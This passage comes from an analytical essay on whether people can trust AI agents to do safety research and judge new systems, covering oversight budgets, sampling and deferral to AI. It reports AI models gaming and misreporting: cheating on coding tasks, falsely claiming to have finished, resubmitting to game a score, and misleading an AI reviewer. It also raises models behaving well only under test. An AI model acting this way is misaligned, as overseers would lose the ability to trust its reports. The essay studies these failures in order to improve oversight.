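6. Agents therefore have to get these judgements right the first time, and nobody yet has a reliable way to train them to do so.

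Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. Even rare mistakes would matter, because each assessment relies on agents that the previous one approved. If each assessment had a 1% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be nearly 10%.

Research is already split into pieces, because people publish it as separate studies. But it is difficult to judge what each study shows about the new agent, and then what they all show together.

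### From an experiment to a different system

Researchers can't put a powerful AI system in charge of something important to see whether it does harm, so they study proxies. They test whether models give honest answers, examine what happens inside them, and build "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately given a fault. For example, researchers might train a small model to hide a goal and then show that a detector finds the goal.

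A reviewer can check the code and statistics of that experiment without reading anything else. But to assess safety, she must also judge how far the result applies to a larger model that nobody trained to hide anything and that might hide a goal differently. Bowkis and colleagues give this kind of question as an example of a subtask that stays fuzzy. She could split it further by asking separately whether the differences in size and training matter, but experts may disagree about those questions too. If she misjudges the experiment's relevance, any assessment that relies on it could be wrong.

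Work that looks crisp also involves such judgements. An agent that searches for harmful behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic setting and how to interpret an odd transcript. If it finds nothing, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor. In a note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and advises readers to also consider the evidence that the model can tell when someone is testing it.

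Outside reviewers have disagreed with a developer about this kind of inference. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff use the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording, and earlier research showing that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Checking only that Anthropic had counted the answers correctly would not have revealed these problems.

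### Ten studies and one assumption

People who judge every study correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion from the studies together if the studies share a false assumption. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, ten papers that seem to show a low risk of scheming all assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system is as likely to be unsafe as safe before anyone studies it, so the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 1. Suppose also that each of ten favourable studies would, on its own, halve those odds. If the studies are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a risk of about 0.1%.

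Now suppose that all ten rest on one assumption, and that after reading them there is still a probability $q$ that it is false. If it is false, the studies are worthless and the risk is still one half. The overall risk is then

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = q \times \frac{1}{2} + (1-q) \times \frac{1}{1025}$$

With $q$ at 10%, the risk is about 5.1%, or 52 times what it seemed to be. Ten more favourable studies that rest on the same assumption hardly help:

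| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Risk after 10 studies | Risk after 20 studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 15.1% | 15.0% |

A single favourable study that doesn't need the assumption would reduce the risk far more. If it also halved the odds, the risk would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%. So whether the studies could all be wrong for the same reason matters much more than how many there are.

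Favourable results can even be a reason to doubt the assumption. Suppose the 10% chance that the assumption is false was estimated before anyone ran the studies. Suppose also that studies based on a false assumption always give a good result, and that sound studies always give one for a safe system but only half the time for an unsafe one. Ten good results then raise the chance that the assumption is false to about 18%, and the risk that the system is unsafe is about 9%.

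A decomposition that can tolerate a few wrong pieces does not help here, because one mistake makes all ten pieces worthless. The four-second assumption similarly undermined several conclusions about the Boeing 737 MAX.

Reviewers can allow for a shared assumption if they know about it, but Bowkis and colleagues expect many to go unnoticed. They name three sources: copies of an agent share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods and concepts. A reviewer might look for links by comparing the papers two at a time, but some links involve three or more. As an analogy, suppose someone tosses two coins and records the result of each toss and whether they matched. Any two of these three records are unrelated, yet together they determine the third. A reviewer with ten papers would have 45 pairs to compare, but 1,013 groups of two or more.

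The links between papers can also change suddenly. Many papers may assume that a model can't influence its own training. If a new model learns to influence its training, all of those papers fail at once, even though nobody has made a new mistake.

An agent could simplify the problem by choosing a few key studies. People could then examine how those depend on each other, but they would have to trust the agent's judgement about which studies matter. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which uncertainties depend on which, with a probability for each. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help. An engineer can use such a network to calculate the effect of a shared assumption like the one above, but only if she has thought to include it.

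### Errors that pass review

Developers often train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. This removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent's research contains 90 obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 82 of the 100. Training then teaches the agent to avoid most obvious errors, leaving five, plus the same ten subtle ones. Reviewers now catch five or six of the 15.

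The work has improved, since about nine errors now get through instead of 18. But reviewers now find about five errors where they used to find 82, so they may think the research is almost free of mistakes when they are missing nearly two thirds of the errors in it. Subtle errors could also become more common if reviewers prefer a convincing wrong result to an honest unclear one. When Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics with a weaker judge, the model similarly learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

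Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think training optimises AI research more strongly for approval. They give other reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find. An agent testing whether a model is scheming might name the test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A person would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it. Agents also produce a lot of research, so reviewers are under pressure to read quickly. And some future arguments may use concepts that people can't understand.

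These are mostly predictions. Current systems do make errors of this kind, though many are easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task 29% of the time.

A study of research proposals hints that AI work can look better than it is. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six AI models with papers that human researchers published later. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals lower, but the gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. The study doesn't show that training for approval caused this pattern. But a hurried reviewer who relies on presentation will overrate such proposals.

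### When there is a score to improve

Some safety research avoids much of this difficulty, because a test can show whether a method worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around safety training. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods and sharing their results. A separate program scored each method on several benchmarks.

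For each benchmark, the researchers measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is

$$\sqrt[3]{c_1 c_2 c_3}$$

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This scoring suits a safety test because a method can't make up for failing one benchmark by doing well on the others.

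For each fault, the agents' leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This raised the model's score in an automated safety audit to 65%, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, so they don't seem to have needed much guidance on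 this kind of problem.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In eight, agents tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their plans. None of the final methods the researchers reported came from detected cheating. However, the reviewer and the model that confirmed the cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared the agents' blind spots.

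Chen and colleagues limit their claim to faults that people can already measure, and warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Agents can't improve a score for a fault that nobody has discovered. When the researchers had agents work on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't extend to other tests. Knowing that these ten faults are rarer is useful to someone deciding whether the next system is safe, but she still has to judge whether they are the faults that matter and whether the benchmarks measure them well.

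frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes dividing the work along these lines. People could give agents the tasks with a score that anyone can check, even if they don't trust the agents. They would then have more time to choose what to measure, interpret surprising results and judge whether a method will keep working on smarter models. This would help with the volume of work, but it leaves people with the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

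### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people and AI models make one such judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety experiments. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. The researchers worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

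Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident, but stayed near chance for the rest. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

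The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answer 60% of the time. The other models all scored close enough to 50% that chance could explain their results. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so it is hard to tell which models are better.

Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. This implies that it was right about only a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Models tended to choose whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore be easy to close.

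The comparison with people also has weaknesses. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, readers pointed out that the people, unlike the models, could talk to each other, and that they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. One of the researchers agreed that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other. The 77% agreement also comes from pairs of proposals chosen because somebody saw a clear difference between them, so agreement on ordinary proposals would be lower.

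Nobody carried out the proposed experiments, so the test measures agreement with experts and can't show whether the experts were right. Suppose each pair has a right answer and two researchers each find it with probability $a$, making independent mistakes. They then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 53% would mean that each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% would mean about 87%. But if they make the same mistakes, they can agree often and still be wrong.

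Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. A second reader can easily correct such mistakes. The two most common causes are harder to fix. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A safety assessment would need both kinds of judgement.

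AI systems seem to be better at designing studies than at choosing what to study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses in which AI systems now show better judgement about experiments than a baseline of human experts. In their own test on political economy, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

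### Making the judgements easier

One possible remedy is to train agents on tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to harder tasks. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. Someone also has to judge the new experiment to find out whether the skill carried over. Bowkis and colleagues say developers would need either a much better theory of how training generalises or a better way to judge the hard task directly.

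People could better judge from many studies whether an AI system is safe if they chose and trained reviewers carefully, had agents point out the important decisions in their own work, or used structured discussions like those in *TASTE*. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these measures will be enough and hope that splitting the judgement will help further. They think splitting is useful even if some pieces aren't crisp, as long as people can judge each piece more reliably than the whole. They leave open how often this is true of safety research.

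The gain from splitting a question also depends on the rule for combining the judgements. Suppose reviewers would judge the whole question correctly 60% of the time, but each of five pieces correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. If the verdict needs all five judgements to be right, it will be right only 59% of the time, so splitting hasn't helped. If it needs only three of the five to be right, it will be right 99% of the time. Shared mistakes would lower that figure. For example, it would be 90% if reviewers who got one piece wrong always got all five wrong.

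Bowkis and colleagues therefore want new methods for combining uncertain, related answers. They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can read. To score these studies, a second agent would read only them and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. People would then have fewer connections between studies to work out. But if the original studies share a false assumption, the condensed ones could score perfectly and still be wrong.

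Researchers can test such methods on questions whose answers they know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts find easy and laypeople find hard, and research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. Researchers could also have one team instruct an agent to hide errors in papers while another team looks for them with AI help. Unlike the proposals in *TASTE*, these papers would come with a definite list of errors to check against, but the list would cover only the kinds of error that somebody had thought to hide.

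## Positions on keeping people as the final check

Someone who has to decide whether to release an AI system may be unable to split the question into pieces she can judge. Writers on AI safety disagree about what she should do then. Some would use AI only for work that people can check. Others would give the checkers more help, have them check a sample, or find out whether the AI system deserves trust and then accept its judgement.

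### Using AI only for work people can check

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse. He said refusing means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do."

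If people remain the final check, how much they would lose depends on what they refuse. If they refused everything they can't follow, they would lose Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody can read but several programs have checked. If they refused only what they can't check, they would keep that proof and perhaps the accelerator too, since engineers could build one section and measure whether the beam stays on course. They would still lose work that nobody can check by reasoning and that is too dangerous or slow to test, such as a plan for handling the arrival of much more capable AI, which people can try only once.

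In the April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is hopeful that people can check a large part of the work on aligning AI. Much of this research is empirical, and experiments can show who is right. The rest is conceptual, so people can judge it only by thinking and arguing. People have a good record of judging experiments but a much weaker one in philosophy and politics. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that empirical research will be enough to build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and that this system could help with the conceptual part. If he is right, people could keep to checkable work for some time without losing much. But if building that system takes a lot of conceptual help from AI, the plan is circular unless the help comes from another system.

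Christiano's main worry about going slowly is that developers who wait until they understand everything will fall behind competitors who don't. Even without that pressure, he thought the problem would remain maybe a third as large, because people want new technology soon. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, describes the same pressure in companies, drawing on a paper by the economist Christian Catalini and two colleagues. AI has made work cheap to produce but not to check, so some firms use the work before anyone has fully checked it. Catalini doubts that calls to limit AI to assisting people will hold.

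Competition puts firms that refuse unchecked AI work at a disadvantage, but that doesn't make the work any safer. A government could reduce the disadvantage by holding all firms to the same rule. A more basic difficulty is that people who refuse an AI system's advice still have to make the hard judgement themselves. If developers want to release the next system, someone has to decide whether it is safe, and people may be no better at that than the AI system was.

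### What a larger checking budget buys

Shlegeris, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), argues that people could usually judge an AI system's action if they spent long enough on it, but that they don't have time to do this for every action. He therefore sees AI assistance mainly as a way to help people check better in each hour they spend.

Suppose reviewers have 1,000 hours to check 10,000 changes to a program. If they divide the time evenly, each change gets six minutes. If they instead review only the 200 changes an AI monitor rates most suspicious, each gets five hours. If AI tools also make the reviewers three times as fast, they can do checks on each change that would take 15 hours without the tools. This works well as long as the monitor rarely misses a bad change among the other 9,800.

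Developers might also need fewer judgements in future. If larger models learn more from each one, it could make sense to spend days on a single judgement. Shlegeris would like to see research on this, and on how the quality of checking changes with the resources people put into it.

He accepts that some actions could be too subtle to check even with a project's whole budget. He finds this implausible for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, because he doesn't expect them to be much smarter than people. His view seems reasonable for a flaw hidden in code, which people are more likely to find the longer they look.

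For other judgements, more time may not help much. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists philosophy and other conceptual work as areas where people can't get a highly accurate answer just by putting in more effort. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could judge a new piece of string theory, even if someone split up the task and AI systems debated the relevant points.

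Simple arithmetic shows where a budget stops helping. Suppose $n$ reviewers each estimate the risk that a system is dangerous, and someone averages their answers. Each reviewer has an independent error of typically $\sigma$ percentage points, and all of them share an error of $b$ points. The average is then typically off by

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 10 and $b$ is 5, one reviewer is off by about 11 points, four reviewers by about 7, and 100 reviewers by about 5.1. The error stays above 5 however many reviewers the developers hire. To get it below 5, they need a better method or new facts.

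Time spent is also an unreliable measure of checking. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who use AI, adjusted how carefully they checked its work to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. That can be sensible, but some kept up a conversation with the AI without thinking about the content. One didn't notice that they had stopped checking properly until the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

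AI assistance can also influence the verdict. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) warns that reviewers of scientific papers may defer to AI suggestions, and calls for studies of whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on. Any AI errors that reviewers pass on become part of the shared error $b$.

### What sampling requires of the rest

People could check some of the work and trust the rest. For example, AI agents might do the equivalent of several years of research on whether to trust a new system, recording every step. They could arrange the result as claims, each with evidence that a reader can check separately. A reviewer would read the main argument, look into a few claims, and ask whether the agents had considered some objection or run some test. The agents would point her to the relevant records. If she kept finding that they had already done what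 she would have done, she might conclude that more work of her own would add little.

Suppose she reads $n$ pieces chosen at random and finds nothing wrong, and that she would recognise a fraction $r$ of the faulty pieces she reads. With 95% confidence, the share of all pieces that are faulty is then below about

$$\frac{3}{rn}$$

If she reads 300 of 100,000 pieces and recognises every fault, up to 1% could still be faulty, which is 1,000 pieces. If she recognises only half the faults, the limit doubles to 2,000. She can therefore trust the rest only if several things are true:

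- The conclusion survives that many faulty pieces, wherever they are.
- The pieces she didn't read are like those she did. They may not be if the agents could predict which ones she would read.
- She can recognise the faults that matter, including missing evidence.
- No single fault can do great harm before someone finds it, as a code change that secretly lets attackers in could.

The reviewer who asks about objections is more likely to find the faults she expects, but because she isn't sampling at random, she can't use the result to estimate how many other faults there are. She also relies on the agents to show her the relevant records. Developers could estimate $r$, the share of errors that reviewers find, by planting errors. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors, $r$ is about 0.8 for errors of that kind.

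### Judging the system instead of its work

Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check what it says or find out who wrote it and how. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and notes that people usually combine the two. The less able they are to judge an AI system's output, the more they have to rely on evidence about the system itself.

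*Safety Cases* (2024) describes an early version of this idea. If AI advisers judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers do, developers could rely on the advisers' judgment that another system is safe. According to the paper, the advisers' competence should be easy to verify from their behavior.

Carlsmith mentions that the safety researcher Josh Clymer has focused on a further step, at which people trust AI systems enough to replace human researchers with them. Human researchers make mistakes and have selfish motives, so the AI systems would only need to be more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace, not perfectly safe. Developers could test capability much as employers do, with interviews and trial tasks. They could also remove recent research from a model's training data and see whether the model makes the same discoveries. Trustworthiness is harder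 to test, because a system might behave well only during tests.

Even leaving that danger aside, Redwood Research expects testing to be hard, because people need to know how a system will behave on tasks they couldn't have checked, and tests on checkable tasks aren't enough by themselves. One of its proposals is to train models with deliberately weak supervision, then use much better checks to find out whether they learned to do good work or only to satisfy weak supervisors. If the work stays good when developers weaken the supervision, it may also stay good on tasks that are too hard for their best checks. Redwood also proposes testing whether a system can reproduce research that organisations have done but never published.

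These tests can be slow, because people may need many months or years to check the result of a project that would take them several years and depends on long conceptual arguments. If a test relies on poor human judgement, developers may end up with a system that copies people's mistakes.

Redwood Research hopes that the first trusted system won't have to be perfect, because it can work on making its successors more trustworthy. Suppose each new generation adds $s$ faults and repairs a share $c$ of those it inherits:

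$$d_{t+1} = (1-c)\,d_t + s$$

If each generation adds one fault and repairs half of the old ones, the number settles at two. If it repairs none, there are 20 after 20 generations. But a system can repair only what it recognises as a fault, so the repaired fraction $c$ is zero for a mistaken belief that every generation shares. Redwood Research thinks something like this self-correction is real but is unsure how easy it is to start. It thinks the chance is perhaps above 90% that AI systems would manage the risks if they got a good start, even with a lead of only about a month. That estimate doesn't include the chance of a bad start, which the tests are supposed to rule out.

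Judging an AI system has an advantage over judging each thing it produces, because people can spend months on one judgement and then rely on it thousands of times. A hospital does this when it hires a surgeon, but it can look at the results of her earlier operations. An AI system has no such record of decisions about how to handle the arrival of more powerful AI, so someone has to decide whether its results in string theory, say, are good evidence of how well it would make those decisions. That is another fuzzy judgement of the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Deferring to AI therefore leaves far fewer judgements to make, but doesn't avoid the problem.

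Training can also make an adviser look more trustworthy than it is. Suppose a foundation wrongly believes that powerful AI is decades away, and its judges prefer essays that agree. An adviser trained on their verdicts will learn to agree too.

People could also defer to AI systems on some tasks and not on others. Redwood Research suggests that people could keep making the strategic choices until later AI systems are good enough to take over. This is a sensible compromise if those choices are few and people have time to make them, but AI systems that work much faster than people may not leave them much time.

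### Hiring an expert you can't judge

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argues that people who ask AI to solve alignment wouldn't know which questions to ask and couldn't tell an expert from a confident fraud. If the work failed, they might not notice, so they couldn't learn from the failure. He compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent, without realising that this makes no sense.

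He thinks that more honest or more capable AI would do little about this, because the main obstacle is the client's ignorance. He proposes that people learn more about alignment themselves. Even partial understanding makes them more likely to notice a mistake, so they don't have to become complete experts.

One reader replied that people successfully hire others to think for them all the time, and that Apple's chief executive couldn't design an iPhone alone. Wentworth answered that this usually works because the work is fairly standard and other experts can tell when someone does it badly. He gave the example of his uncle in the septic business, who paid someone to write an app to track his customers and got a mess. Another reader pointed out that nobody needs to know programming to see that an app is slow and full of bugs. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle still couldn't tell which developers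 were competent and probably didn't know how much better the app could have been.

The moon landing is a better counterexample, because President Kennedy didn't need to understand rockets to see whether the astronauts had landed and come home. Wentworth's argument is therefore much weaker when the client can see the result and tolerate a few failures. It is strong for a safety assessment, because developers may discover that the assessment was wrong only after the system has done harm.

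A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay objects that people can often check an idea they couldn't have thought of. Otherwise, even someone who had solved alignment couldn't convince anyone. The reviewer thinks developers could get some value from AI advice if they moved one step at a time and guarded against deception. This is a fair reply to the claim that ignorant clients gain nothing, but checking an idea can be easier than inventing it and still be too hard, as the researchers' disagreements in *TASTE* suggest. The reviewer also concedes that an AI system that explains other subjects well might not explain alignment well, and that people who don't understand alignment can't reliably test whether it does.

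### When checkers lose their skill

Wentworth wants people to become better judges, but relying on AI may make them worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, leaving them least prepared when they most need to step in. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI. She may lose the sense of what is missing from a contract that she developed by drafting hundreds herself.

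The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI assistance became routine there. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

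The doctors may have lost some skill, but there are other explanations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published criticisms. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this type of AI didn't help doctors detect more, which makes it harder to explain why they would depend on it. Prospective studies can avoid some of these problems because researchers decide beforehand what to record. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) used this design with doctors of different levels of experience in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

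Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of a short-term effect. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who had AI help for about ten minutes and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. But someone who gives up on a sum because she has just had help may still be able to do it, and the experiments can't show what happens to an expert's judgement over several years.

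Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills. Their worry isn't evidence that skills are declining, but even a modest loss would matter for a final check. If reviewers went from catching 90% of errors to 80%, twice as many would get through.

The World Economic Forum piece recommends that organisations have people practise regularly without AI, as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot, and adopt rules that require reviewers to show they can overrule the system. Rosen (2026) writes in *Is AI making us dumber?* that tools that guide people instead of giving them answers may help them keep their skills.

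Training the next generation of reviewers may be harder. Murray reports Catalini's concern that AI is taking over the entry-level work through which people gain the experience they need to check AI's work. Much of that entry-level work consists of small, well-defined pieces, which are the easiest to give to AI. A junior engineer who writes and tests single functions for several years learns how a whole program can fail. If AI does all of those pieces, fewer people may learn to make the judgements that can't be split into pieces. Employers could keep some of this work for juniors even when AI does it faster, but they would have to pay for training whose benefit may not appear for ten years.
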